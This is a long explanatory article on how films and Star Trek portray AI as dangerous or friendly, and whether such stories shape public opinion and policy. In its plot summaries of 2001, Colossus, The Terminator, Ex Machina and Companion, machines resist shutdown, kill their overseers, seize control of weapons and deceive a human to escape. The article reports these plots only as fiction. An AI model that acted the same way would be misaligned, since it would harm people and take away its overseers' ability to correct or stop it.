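# Dystopian and optimistic portrayals of artificial intelligence in Hollywood and Star Trek, and their effect on public views

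## Kinds of AI portrayal, and how a film could change opinion

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation or planning a route. Film-makers portrayed such machines well before engineers had made much progress in building them. Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* showed a humanlike robot in 1927, almost thirty years before American researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Hollywood's best-known later examples include HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968); Skynet, the military network that tries to exterminate humanity in *The Terminator* (1984); and Data, the android officer of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94).

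Scientists, officials and journalists often assume that such characters affect public opinion of real AI, usually for the worse. This is reasonable but hard to test, because people who choose to watch science fiction may already differ from those who don't.

### What counts as AI on screen

The Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on stories about AI in 2017 and 2018. The Royal Society's report on them, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, counts as AI any machine that people consider intelligent, and includes cyborgs, which are part human and part machine. By that definition, stories about AI go back to Homer, whose god of smithing has gold attendants who can think and speak. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots rebel and destroy their masters.

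On screen, the definition covers robots, which have bodies and move about; androids, which are robots that look like people; ship's computers such as HAL; and disembodied voices such as Samantha, the operating system a lonely man falls in love with in *Her* (2013). The designer Christopher Noessel, who compiled a catalogue of screen AI for *Untold AI* (2018), left out some borderline cases. He excluded the sliding doors of *Star Trek*, which seem to detect whether a person intends to walk through them, because they matter so little. He also excluded the robot women of the *Austin Powers* comedies, because nobody can tell which parts of a joke are real within the film's world.

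Noessel sorts what remains by ability. Narrow AI does one kind of task, like a robot vacuum cleaner. General AI can take on any kind of task, roughly as a person can, and HAL is an example. Superintelligent AI is far smarter than any person. Screenwriters strongly prefer general AI, and Noessel points out that Skynet is not all that smart. He explains that a general AI is easy to write because it is like a person with one or two differences, whereas a real superintelligence would outthink the hero in every scene and leave no plot.

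Screen AI also tends to have a body. The Royal Society attributes this to people using themselves as the model of an intelligent being, imagining machines doing human jobs, and needing actors to look at in film and television. This may affect how people picture real AI, much of which has no body. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked British adults to describe AI to a friend, and a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots.

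A dystopian portrayal is a story in which AI mainly harms, rules or replaces people, as in *The Terminator*. An optimistic portrayal is a story in which AI mainly helps people or lives with them as an equal, as Data does aboard the *Enterprise*. Many films fall somewhere between the two, so both definitions include the word "mainly". *Terminator 2* (1991) sets a protective machine against a murderous one, and *Her* is tender for most of its length but ends with the machine leaving.

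Commercial and dramatic pressures favour dystopian stories about AI. Stories need conflict, and a film about a perfect world would be dull. According to the Royal Society's write-up, studios also finance new films on the strength of old ones, which encourages them to repeat successful formulas. Noessel notes that an evil machine is a convenient villain because audiences can hate it without hating any country or ideology. Years of such stories may leave people with a detailed picture of AI going wrong and only a vague one of it going well, a difference that the researchers Vicsek and Pinter call an imagination gap.

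### Four hopes and the fears inside them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at Cambridge, found that dystopian and optimistic ideas about AI are connected. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they used a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction to sort what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a fear that grows out of it.

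The hope of immortality, that AI will conquer disease and perhaps death, is paired with the fear of inhumanity, that people who alter themselves to live longer will stop being themselves. *RoboCop* (1987) shows both when a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine and he comes back without most of his memories. The hope of ease, that machines will take over the drudgery, is paired with the fear of obsolescence, that nobody will need human beings any more. In *WALL-E* (2008), the passengers of a spaceship have almost forgotten how to walk because machines do so much for them.

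Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy every other desire, including the desire for company. It turns into alienation when people come to prefer machines to one another, which is the underlying worry in *Her*. Dominance is the hope of power over one's enemies through better weapons and defences. The corresponding fear is uprising, in which the weapons turn on their owners, as Skynet does after starting as a defence system.

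Cave and Dihal argue that control separates each hope about AI from the corresponding fear. A researcher at one of the Royal Society's workshops reached a similar view after analysing the subtitles of more than 100,000 films, where control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in the films about AI. In a lecture, Dihal explained that a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that those same qualities would let it decide not to. For example, a machine could hardly be a friend if it couldn't refuse us, or be much use as a general if it couldn't judge for itself.

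There is some evidence that the public finds some hopeful visions of AI worrying. In their British survey, Cave and colleagues described the hopes in cheerful terms, yet 30% of people felt concerned about AI as a perfect friend and only 11% felt excited. An optimistic film may therefore not make its audience optimistic. A viewer can enjoy a story about a devoted artificial companion and still worry about what such companions would do to marriage, and a researcher who classified the film as positive would mispredict that reaction.

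### Counting friendly and hostile machines

How often does AI play the villain? Three attempts at a count give different answers, partly because they counted different things.

Noessel began at a retreat in Norway, where he and a small group wrote down every screen AI they could remember. He then added titles from a Wikipedia list and IMDb, for a total of about 120 films and series. To measure tone in *Untold AI*, he scored each title from −2, very negative about AI, to 2, very positive, a measure he calls deliberately crude. The *Terminator* series starts at −2 and rises once Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot changes sides. *Transformers* gets 0 because its good robots balance its bad ones. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* gets 2 because of Data, even though Data has an evil brother, Lore.

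Noessel's average score starts far below zero with *Metropolis*. The friendly robots of 1950s films such as *Forbidden Planet* raise it to a peak around 1960. Machines are then neutral to bad until about 1980, after which the stories become mixed. The average over the whole period to 2017 is slightly negative, but a handful of different scores could make it positive. The trend line on his chart ended just above zero, and he could not say why. He was also puzzled that robots and bodiless AIs both averaged a little above neutral, while general and superintelligent AIs averaged a little below.

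There are other reasons to be cautious about the count. Noessel reports that 84% of his titles contain robots, 42% contain bodiless AI and 16% contain both. Counting the overlap only once, those figures add up to 110% of the titles, so at least one must be wrong. Each *Terminator* film counts as one title, and so do all seven seasons of *The Next Generation* together. The original *Star Trek* is not on the list. Noessel also decided every score himself, and in *Untold AI* he describes the related work of listing the lessons about AI that each story teaches as "much more of a craft than a science".

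*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, published in the data newsletter Stat Significant after the 2025 release of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, covers far more films. It used a model trained to read more than 24,000 plot summaries on Wikipedia, pick out the films with an AI character and classify that character as friend or foe. AI characters became much more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in about 15% of mainstream films. They are villains roughly half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years.

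Using a model to read summaries makes it possible to cover thousands of films that no catalogue would include, but the article reports no check of the model's classifications against a human reader's. The summaries may also bias the result, because a synopsis will always mention a computer that murders the crew but may leave out one that quietly flies the ship. If so, the true share of villains is below half. It is also unclear how to classify *Terminator 2* as either friend or foe, since it has both a friendly and a hostile machine.

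The tone of AI portrayals can slowly improve, as Noessel found, even if half of all AI characters have been villains for seventy years. In *Untold AI*, Noessel places the machine that is evil for no given reason mostly between 1965 and 1985, and writes that film-makers have largely stopped telling that story since, except in the *Terminator* series. Later villains usually have a motive or a mistake behind them. An AI that kills because its makers gave it a badly chosen goal still counts as a villain, but a human scorer may well judge the film less hostile to AI in general.

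Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) took the most formal approach, in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. Seven members of Japan's association of science fiction writers, six of them critics, helped to choose 115 fictional AIs dating from 1912 to 2019. Two experts then rated each AI on features such as friendliness, consciousness, learning and human shape, using a five-step scale that the researchers converted to values from 0 to 1. Agreement between the raters was high, at 0.86 out of 1 on a statistic that corrects for chance matches.

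A clustering program sorted the 115 AIs into four types: 46 humanlike characters, such as Astro Boy; 26 "buddies", conscious tools or vehicles that work alongside people, such as HAL; 25 infrastructure systems, which are networked and run facilities; and 18 unintelligent machines. The average friendliness is 0.82 for infrastructure, the type that includes Skynet, and about 0.73 for all the AIs, much friendlier than the films portray AI.

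The sample represents films poorly, though, because 93 of the 115 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. The experts chose works for their influence and originality, and tried to include a variety. Near-perfect agreement between two raters doesn't show that the sample resembles what ordinary viewers have seen. Stat Significant's count of ordinary films is unchecked, but it is probably a better guide to what audiences absorb, and the portrayals in it are divided.

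### From the screen to society

Suppose that these stories do have effects. They could reach the world by three routes.

A film could most obviously change opinion by influencing the people who watch it. Most people know little about how AI works, so they rely on their own use of the technology and on stories. A film might change a viewer's risk perception, which is how likely and how serious they judge a danger to be. It might also change their policy attitude, which is their support for or opposition to a public measure, such as a ban, a rule or research funding. These can change separately. Someone may leave a film more frightened of AI but no keener on regulating it, perhaps because they believe regulation is hopeless.

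Portrayals of AI can also influence policy. The Royal Society's write-up suggests that policymakers may respond to a popular story because voters care about it or because it has influenced the policymakers themselves. Groundless fears might lead to rules that stifle useful technology, while inflated hopes might leave a dangerous industry unregulated or direct research money to a fashionable field. Nuclear power is a precedent for both. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still holding the phrase against the industry decades later. Frightening stories can be useful even when they are exaggerated. Some workshop participants thought that fear of nuclear disaster had done some good because it taught the people who built reactors to take safety seriously.

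Fiction can also shape technology without changing public opinion, when engineers build what they saw or read. Osawa and colleagues collect examples. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. The Japanese engineer Masahiko Inami has said that *Ghost in the Shell*, a cyberpunk story with an invisibility suit, influenced his work on making objects look transparent. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order, appear in a robot charter at Chiba University and in a Korean one. Dihal told the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a US Navy report also refers to the laws, which she found "slightly terrifying". Her worry is reasonable, because Asimov invented the laws to generate plots, and most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about robots behaving in ways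 that nobody could have predicted from the laws.

The best anecdotes are about the engineers' route, and most of them concern books. They are also weaker evidence than they look, because a company that borrows a name from a novel might have built the same vacuum cleaner under another name.

### How a story might change a mind

Psychologists and media researchers have described several processes by which a film or image could affect a viewer's opinions. These processes differ in how long the effect should last and how researchers could detect it.

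Framing means describing the same thing in different words or pictures. A campaigner who says "killer robots" and a general who says "autonomous weapons" may be talking about the same machine. Researchers usually study framing with a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups get different wording, pictures or question order. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers asked people for their views on AI before and after they read randomly assigned packets, which differed in how far they described AI in human terms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children mobilised people most and warnings about human extinction, the most familiar threat in films, mobilised them least. But a slogan has no characters or suspense, so the result may not hold for films.

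Priming means bringing a subject to mind just before a question, so that it affects the answer. A pollster who shows people a picture of the Terminator's metal skeleton and then asks about AI may get gloomier answers than one who shows them nothing, even if the picture taught them nothing and changed none of their beliefs. The effect might be gone by the next day, so researchers who question viewers straight after a film cannot tell priming from persuasion.

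Narrative transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that readers in this state argue with the story less and feel more for its characters, which moves their beliefs closer to those the story implies. If so, a gripping film should change opinion more than a dull one with the same message, and an optimistic film might persuade as well as a dystopian one if it is equally gripping.

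Cultivation is a slower process, in which years of viewing bring people's beliefs closer to what the screen usually shows. George Gerbner developed the theory from research on television violence. It predicts, for example, that heavy viewers of crime-filled television will overestimate their own chance of meeting violence. Cultivation needs a steady message, so the counts of film tone matter. If AI is a villain about half the time, it is unclear which way decades of film-going should push opinion, unless viewers remember the villains better than the helpers.

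Researchers cannot assign volunteers to watch twenty years of television, so they look for cultivation by comparing the opinions of heavy and light viewers. This comparison has a serious flaw.

### Why a link does not prove an effect

People choose what they watch, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers before they saw any film. This problem is called self-selection, and an invented example shows how much it can matter. A town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are technology enthusiasts. Among the enthusiasts, 80% watch a lot of science fiction and 70% like AI. Among the other 800 adults, 25% watch a lot of science fiction and 30% like AI. No film has ever changed anybody's mind in this town, so within each group watchers and non-watchers are equally likely to like AI.

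| | Watch a lot of science fiction | Of these, like AI | Watch little | Of these, like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 enthusiasts | 160 | 112 (70%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| 800 others | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 360 | 172 (48%) | 640 | 208 (32.5%) |

In the bottom row, 48% of watchers like AI, compared with 32.5% of non-watchers. The whole gap comes from the share of enthusiasts in each group, which is 44% among watchers and only 6% among non-watchers. A pollster who didn't know which respondents were enthusiasts would see only the bottom row, and could wrongly conclude that science fiction makes people warm to AI.

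Self-selection can also hide a real effect. If the example stayed the same except that dystopian films put off ten in every hundred watchers, 60% of the watching enthusiasts and 20% of the other watchers would like AI. That is 96 and 40 people, or 136 of the 360 watchers (38%), which is still above the 32.5% among non-watchers. Someone reading the poll could conclude that the films had made AI more popular, when they had made it less popular among both groups of watchers.

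The usual remedy is to ask people how keen they are on technology and compare those who are equally keen. This works perfectly in the example, because people differ only in enthusiasm and the pollster can measure it. In a real survey, people also differ in age, sex, education and temperament, and researchers can adjust only for what they asked about. Adjusting for enthusiasm can also remove the effect the survey was meant to find, because some people may have become enthusiasts by watching *Star Trek* as children.

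Random assignment avoids both problems. If a coin flip decides who sees the film, enthusiasts land in both groups in about equal numbers, and any later difference in opinion too large to be chance must come from what the groups saw. But such an experiment usually tests one film, or one clip, on people who did not choose it, and measures their opinions within the hour.

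## HAL 9000, Skynet and Hollywood's other dangerous machines

What a film's machine does, and why, should partly determine whether the film makes people afraid of AI and what they fear about it. Seven of the best-known films about dangerous machines differ a good deal in what people built the machine to do, who gave it power, why it turns on people or leaves them, and what stops it.

| Film | Built to | Who gave it power | Why it turns on people or leaves | What stops it |
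|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Run a spaceship | The mission's planners | Its crew plan to disconnect it | An astronaut removes its memory |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Control American nuclear missiles | The president | It decides to prevent war by ruling | Nothing |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Run American defences | The military | It sees people as a threat | Human fighters, and the destruction of the research behind it |
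| *The Matrix* (1999) | Never stated | Its makers, who then lost a war | It uses people as a power supply | One man, and only in part |
| *Her* (2013) | Organise a customer's life and keep him company | The customer | It outgrows him | Nothing, and nobody tries |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Show humanlike intelligence | The man sent to test it | It wants to escape | Nothing |

### Orders that HAL could not reconcile

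HAL runs the *Discovery*, a ship on its way to Jupiter with two astronauts awake and three in hibernation. In an early scene it boasts that no computer of its series has "ever made a mistake or distorted information". It then predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth indicates that HAL has made an error. The two men shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect it if the part does not fail, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

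HAL kills one of the two astronauts who are awake while he is outside the ship putting a part back, switches off the life support of the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back aboard. It tells Bowman that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory one block at a time, while HAL tells him that it is afraid.

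No character in Stanley Kubrick's film explains the breakdown. Just after the shutdown, a recorded briefing tells Bowman that only HAL, of all those on board, had known the real purpose of the voyage, which was to follow a signal from an alien object. The sequel, *2010* (1984), explains that officials had ordered HAL to hide this purpose from the crew, although its designers had built it to report information without distortion or concealment. On this account, HAL goes wrong because it is trying to obey two incompatible instructions. The planners are at fault for giving it both and then putting it in charge of the air supply.

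### Defence systems that nobody could overrule

At the start of *Colossus*, the American president announces that a computer now controls the country's nuclear missiles, arguing that it cannot act out of anger or panic. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply to keep enemies from tampering with it, so Forbin cannot tamper with it either. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and one destroys a Soviet oil complex before the governments give in.

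The combined machine puts Forbin under constant watch, has his colleagues shot for trying to overload it, and blows up missiles in their silos after technicians secretly try to disarm them. It then offers humanity a choice between death and peace under its rule. Forbin swears he will never accept it, and the film ends with Colossus still in control.

Colossus never malfunctions. Its makers asked it to prevent war, and it does so by a method they would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The physicist Stephen Hawking later described the risk from real AI in much the same way. He thought the danger lay in a machine that, even without malice, was extremely good at pursuing goals that differed from ours.

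Skynet is also trusted with control, but it kills far more people than HAL. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted its defence computers to run everything, and that they came to see all people as a threat, including those on their own side. In *Terminator 2*, the military takes human decisions out of strategic defence, and Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die.

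Colossus needs people alive because it wants to govern them, whereas Skynet only wants to survive. In the first *Terminator* film, human fighters are winning the war of the future, so Skynet sends a killing machine back to 1984 to murder their leader's mother, Sarah Connor, before he is born. She crushes it in a hydraulic press. In the second film, she and her allies blow up the laboratory whose work would have led to Skynet. A viewer could reasonably conclude that people should abandon a dangerous technology before anyone finishes it, which no character in *Colossus* gets the chance to do.

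### Captive people and a captive machine

In *The Matrix*, machines keep almost all humans in pods and draw electricity from their bodies. The prisoners don't know this, because the machines feed their brains a simulation of ordinary life in 1999. Morpheus, who leads some of the people who have escaped, explains that humans created the first AI and later fought a war with its descendants. He doesn't know who struck first, but he knows that humans blackened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. The machines then began using humans as a power source.

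*The Matrix* never explains what the first AI was for, so its machines are harder to learn from than HAL or Colossus. The fear in the film is of being enslaved without noticing. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) highlights how the film unsettles ideas of reality and perception. Cypher, one of the rebels, knows the truth and betrays his friends for a comfortable life back in the simulation. His choice is more disturbing than the pods where the machines keep people, since it suggests that some people would accept the arrangement if asked. Neo learns to override the simulation and destroys one of its guards, Agent Smith, but most of humanity is still asleep at the end. The war stops only in the third film, when Neo makes a truce with the machines.

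In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, the owner of a search-engine company, has built a robot named Ava and keeps her locked in his remote house. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week judging whether she is conscious. Ava tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb learns that Nathan plans to replace her with a newer model and wipe her memories, and he reprograms the house so that its doors will open during a power cut.

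Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava had the imagination and understanding of people to use the one way out he had given her, which was to make Caleb want to help her. She succeeded, and Caleb has already changed the doors. Ava and an older robot kill Nathan. Ava locks Caleb in the house and flies away in the helicopter that had come for him.

The fear in Ex Machina is that a captive machine will deceive its way out, which Ava manages because Caleb is kind. She has no missiles or spaceship and gains power by talking to one man, so she is the hardest machine in this group to guard against with locks or military rules. Baker puts more weight on Nathan as a rich man who experiments on machines and people. Both readings fit, because Ava would have had no reason to deceive anyone if Nathan had not made her a prisoner.

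### The machine that moves on

In *Her*, a lonely man named Theodore writes other people's personal letters for a living. He buys an operating system with a voice, Samantha, who sorts his email, makes him laugh and sends a selection of his letters to a publisher, which accepts them. He gradually gives her access to all his files. Near the end he asks how many other people she is talking to, and she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 and is in love with 641 of them.

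In *Her*, Samantha hasn't lied to Theodore about her feelings, and she says she still loves him. She and the other operating systems leave together because they have developed so far that conversation with humans has become unbearably slow for them. The fear is of becoming attached to something that will leave. The product has not malfunctioned, so no safety engineer could have prevented the harm.

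### Why "evil robot" fits so few of them

HAL, Colossus, Skynet and Samantha are not robots, although HAL and Skynet operate some machinery. Ava is a robot, but she faces the erasure of her memories, and many viewers would support a human prisoner who escaped from Nathan's house, at least until the prisoner locked Caleb in. The Terminator, which looks most like an evil robot, is a weapon carrying out Skynet's orders. In the second film, human fighters reprogram a machine of the same model to protect the boy Skynet wants dead. Agent Smith comes closest to being an evil machine in these films. He tells Morpheus that humanity is a virus and that he cannot stand the smell.

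Noessel concluded from his catalogue that film-makers had largely stopped portraying machines as evil for no reason, except in the *Terminator* series. That exception is doubtful, because Skynet sees people as a danger to it in the first film, and in the second they do try to switch it off.

In Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), the NPR critic Bob Mondello grouped these stories differently, suggesting that films of the late twentieth century were about the fear of ceding control to technology and those of the twenty-first about the fear of losing it. This fits Colossus and Skynet, which receive their missiles from governments, and Ava, who takes a freedom that nobody offered. It fits *Her* poorly, because that is a twenty-first-century film in which Theodore willingly gives up control of his life.

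These differences also affect what a viewer might want done. Someone worried by *Colossus* might support a law that keeps humans in charge of nuclear weapons, while someone worried by *Her* might want limits on selling artificial companions to lonely people. A survey that asks only whether films have made people more worried about AI would group these viewers together, and it would miss a viewer who came to distrust inventors like Nathan more than machines like Ava.

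### The voice from *Her* and the voice of ChatGPT

In 2024 *Her* became part of a dispute over one of ChatGPT's voices. OpenAI had added five voices to the chatbot in September 2023, including one named Sky. On 13 May 2024 it demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could converse aloud in real time and make its voice more dramatic on request. That day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted the single word "her" on X. Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced Samantha.

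Johansson thought so too. She said that Altman had asked her in September to voice the system because it would be "comforting to people", and that she had declined (Grantham-Philips, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’*, Associated Press). In her full statement, reposted online as *Statement from Scarlett Johansson*, she said he also told her that she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives". Her lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice, asking how it had made Sky. The company stopped offering the voice on 19 May, and Altman apologised for poor communication but denied that Sky was meant to resemble her.

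The dates are evidence against the claim that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), its casting directors put out a call on 10 May 2023, received more than 400 submissions within a week, and recorded the five chosen actors in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice on 11 September. Besides this company account, there is reporting by the *Washington Post*, whose reporters reviewed documents and recordings and interviewed people involved in the casting. Their article, published in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, confirms that OpenAI hired Sky's actor months before it approached Johansson. The actor's agent, speaking anonymously, said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. The reporters also heard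 brief test recordings, in which the actor's natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

Even if OpenAI did not copy Johansson's voice, the evidence suggests it wanted people to think of the film. Altman approached Johansson a second time on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration, and then posted the film's title. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the *Post* that both facts would count against the company if a jury had to decide. The head of the American recording industry's trade body thought Johansson might have a strong case. He compared it to that of the singer Bette Midler, who won against Ford in the 1980s after the carmaker hired an impersonator to replace her in advertisements.

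The dispute is a good example of a film influencing how a company presents a product, though it shows little influence on what the company builds. The casting flier asked for "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, a description that fits Samantha but also most people who record advertisements.

It also shows how differently people can interpret the same story. Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’* (2024) calls *Her* Altman's favourite film, and he evidently thought its star would reassure people who were nervous of AI. Grantham-Philips calls it a "dystopian romance". Some of OpenAI's staff seem to have been thinking about the film's problem of people falling in love with an AI, if not about the film itself. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on how its models behave, had a film director help with the chatbot's personality,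 and they prepared a reply for users who asked it to be their girlfriend. The chatbot would offer to be "a cheerleader not a participant" in romance.

### Did HAL teach people to fear computers?

Mondello writes in his NPR article that HAL shocked audiences in 1968, because film robots until then had been about "brawn, not brain", and that it impressed the public in a way scientists had not. This slightly overstates HAL's novelty, since a supercomputer plots to rule the world in *The Invisible Boy* (1957) and another rules a city in Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965). His claim about the public can be compared with a survey that the American sociologist Robert S. Lee ran five years before the film.

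Lee studied public attitudes to technology as a consultant to IBM, then the leading computer manufacturer. He described the survey, which consisted of 3,000 personal interviews in May 1963, in the December 1966 issue of the trade magazine Datamation. The interviews were with what he called a scientifically selected cross-section of the American public. Few of these people had ever seen a computer, and most knew of them from newspapers and television events such as election-night broadcasts.

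Lee found two attitudes towards computers. The main one was that they were exciting and useful for business, science and the space programme. The other was an underlying unease, which his analysis traced mainly to the idea of "some sort of science-fiction machine" that could do the thinking people had supposed only people could do, rather than to fear of losing jobs. Lee thought this idea made people feel inferior and less special. The two attitudes were independent, so whether someone admired computers did little to predict whether they also found them disturbing.

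*A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) reprints 17 of Lee's survey statements, taken from a later Australian article. One is "Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening." Others are claims that the machines can think like a human being, may someday be running our lives, and help to create unemployment. The list looks reliable, because *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (Noble and O'Connor, 1986) uses several nearly identical statements, also taken from Lee's work.

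The phrase "electronic brain machine" may have produced part of the unease that Lee measured, because it tells people who have never seen a computer that the machine thinks. Lee had presented the figures at two conferences in 1964, and the 1966 article gives only general findings, without percentages. It shows that the fear existed and what it was about, but not how many people felt it.

Even so, the survey rules out HAL as the origin of the fear, because the interviews took place before the film was released. Lee's main academic paper on the survey came out in 1970, and later writers often use that date. Agnir heads the list of statements "1970", and the abstract of Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) refers to a study of North American attitudes "in 1970". A reader who assumed the interviews took place that year, two years after the film, might well conclude that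 HAL had influenced the answers.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), written for readers of *Fortune*, also discussed the fear that machines might surpass human brainpower. The scholarly essay *Man and Machine in the 1960s* groups *2001* and *Colossus* with *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* (both 1964), films from a time when Americans were worried about hydrogen bombs, pesticides and the military's influence on industry. Kubrick may have frightened audiences so effectively because the calm-voiced HAL was a threat they already half believed in.

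HAL could still have spread the fear, strengthened it, or kept it alive among people too young to remember electronic brains. To find out, somebody would have needed to put Lee's questions to a similar American sample after 1968. The closest available evidence is the Australian survey, in which Morrison put the questions to students at the University of New England in 1983. The most important group of attitudes in his results concerned lost jobs, dehumanisation and the power of computers over people's lives, whereas in Lee's it was the belief in computers as a beneficial tool.

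"Most important" has a technical meaning in both studies. Lee and Morrison used factor analysis, which finds sets of statements that people tend to answer alike and ranks each set by how much of the variation between people it accounts for. A factor can rank first because people disagree sharply about it, even if most of them reject it, so Morrison's result doesn't prove that most Australians were afraid. The two studies are also hard to compare, because one surveyed students and the other a national sample, in different countries and twenty years apart. If anything, the comparison suggests that worry had moved away from the thinking machine, which would be surprising if HAL had been the main influence.

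Lee also found that, among educated people without technical training, those who met computers indirectly through work or friends were less uneasy about them than similar people who didn't, and those who used computers themselves felt almost no unease. Self-selection could explain some of this, since nervous people may avoid computers, but Lee thought familiarity itself helped. If he was right, stories should have the most influence on people who know the technology only from stories, and in 1968 HAL would have had a very large audience of such people.

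### AI villains in 2025 and 2026

Recent films have kept many of the old plots. The rogue AI of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) goes after the world's nuclear arsenals, as Skynet did. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the murderous doll of an earlier film comes back to fight a military android based on her stolen design, much as Schwarzenegger's Terminator came back to fight a newer model in *Terminator 2*. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man arrives from the future to recruit the customers of a diner against an AI. Flickering Myth's *AI is here to slay in trailer for sci-fi thriller C.O.G* (2026) describes *C.O.G.*, due in September 2026, as the story of a technology start-up thrown into chaos by its own AI.

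*Companion* (2025) resembles *Ex Machina* (2014) but is told from the machine's point of view. Iris believes she is a woman on a weekend away with her boyfriend, Josh, but she is a rented robot. Josh has altered her settings so that she will kill a rich man and take the blame. She gets hold of his phone, raises her own intelligence and defeats him. Viewers of *Ex Machina* could argue about whether Ava was a victim or a predator, but *Companion* leaves little doubt that Josh is the villain.

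Film-makers have also started to make films about AI companies. *Artificial* (2026), Luca Guadagnino's $40 million drama about OpenAI, is a warning about AI in which Andrew Garfield plays Altman. Altman's favourite film, released thirteen years earlier, imagined a friendly operating system. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, describes Garfield's Altman as scheming and treats Ilya Sutskever, a researcher and OpenAI co-founder, as the film's moral centre. The studio Amazon MGM shelved the film, and the distributor Neon took it up.

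Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, sees a wave of films about technology villains and suggests that they could damage the industry's plans for AI or rebound badly on Hollywood. He reports no measured change in public opinion to support either prediction. The turn to human villains is also not entirely new. Nathan in *Ex Machina* (2014) was a technology boss with a cruel streak, and officials made the real blunder in *2001*. The main change is that film-makers can now use real companies and real names.

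The older films are also getting attention again. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) is a guide to films and series in which AI takes over the world, written for readers who feel that this is already happening. In *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) introduced a discussion of killer machines in film by saying that these stories now "feel more real than ever". Lee (1966) discussed the work of the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who expected everyday contact with computers to end people's unease. Lee was less sure, especially about how people without technical training would react to programs that could converse with them. People who watch *2001* today may already have talked to such programs.

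## Star Trek's computers and androids

People often cite *Star Trek* as an example of friendly AI on screen. Noessel gave *The Next Generation* his highest score for tone because of one character, the android Data. The original series (1966–69) is missing from his catalogue and would probably have scored much lower. Its writers often had the crew of the starship *Enterprise* fight a computer, and Captain James Kirk often won by arguing with it until it broke down.

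### The computers that Kirk talked into collapse

In "The Return of the Archons" (1967), the *Enterprise* visits a planet whose people are calm and obedient except during a scheduled night of riot and assault. They serve Landru, who turns out to be a computer. The real Landru, a leader who died 6,000 years earlier, programmed it after saving his people from war, and it has kept order ever since by controlling their minds. The computer destroys itself after Kirk and his science officer, Spock, persuade it that it has harmed the society by removing free will, and with it all creativity.

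Nomad, in "The Changeling" (1967), is a space probe from Earth that merged with an alien probe after an accident. The alien probe was designed to sterilise soil samples, and the combined machine tries to wipe out anything imperfect. It has already killed the four billion inhabitants of one star system. It obeys Kirk only because it mistakes him for its creator, a man named Roykirk. Kirk tells Nomad that it made this error, failed to notice it, and by its own rule should have destroyed itself. Nomad blows up seconds after the crew gets it off the ship.

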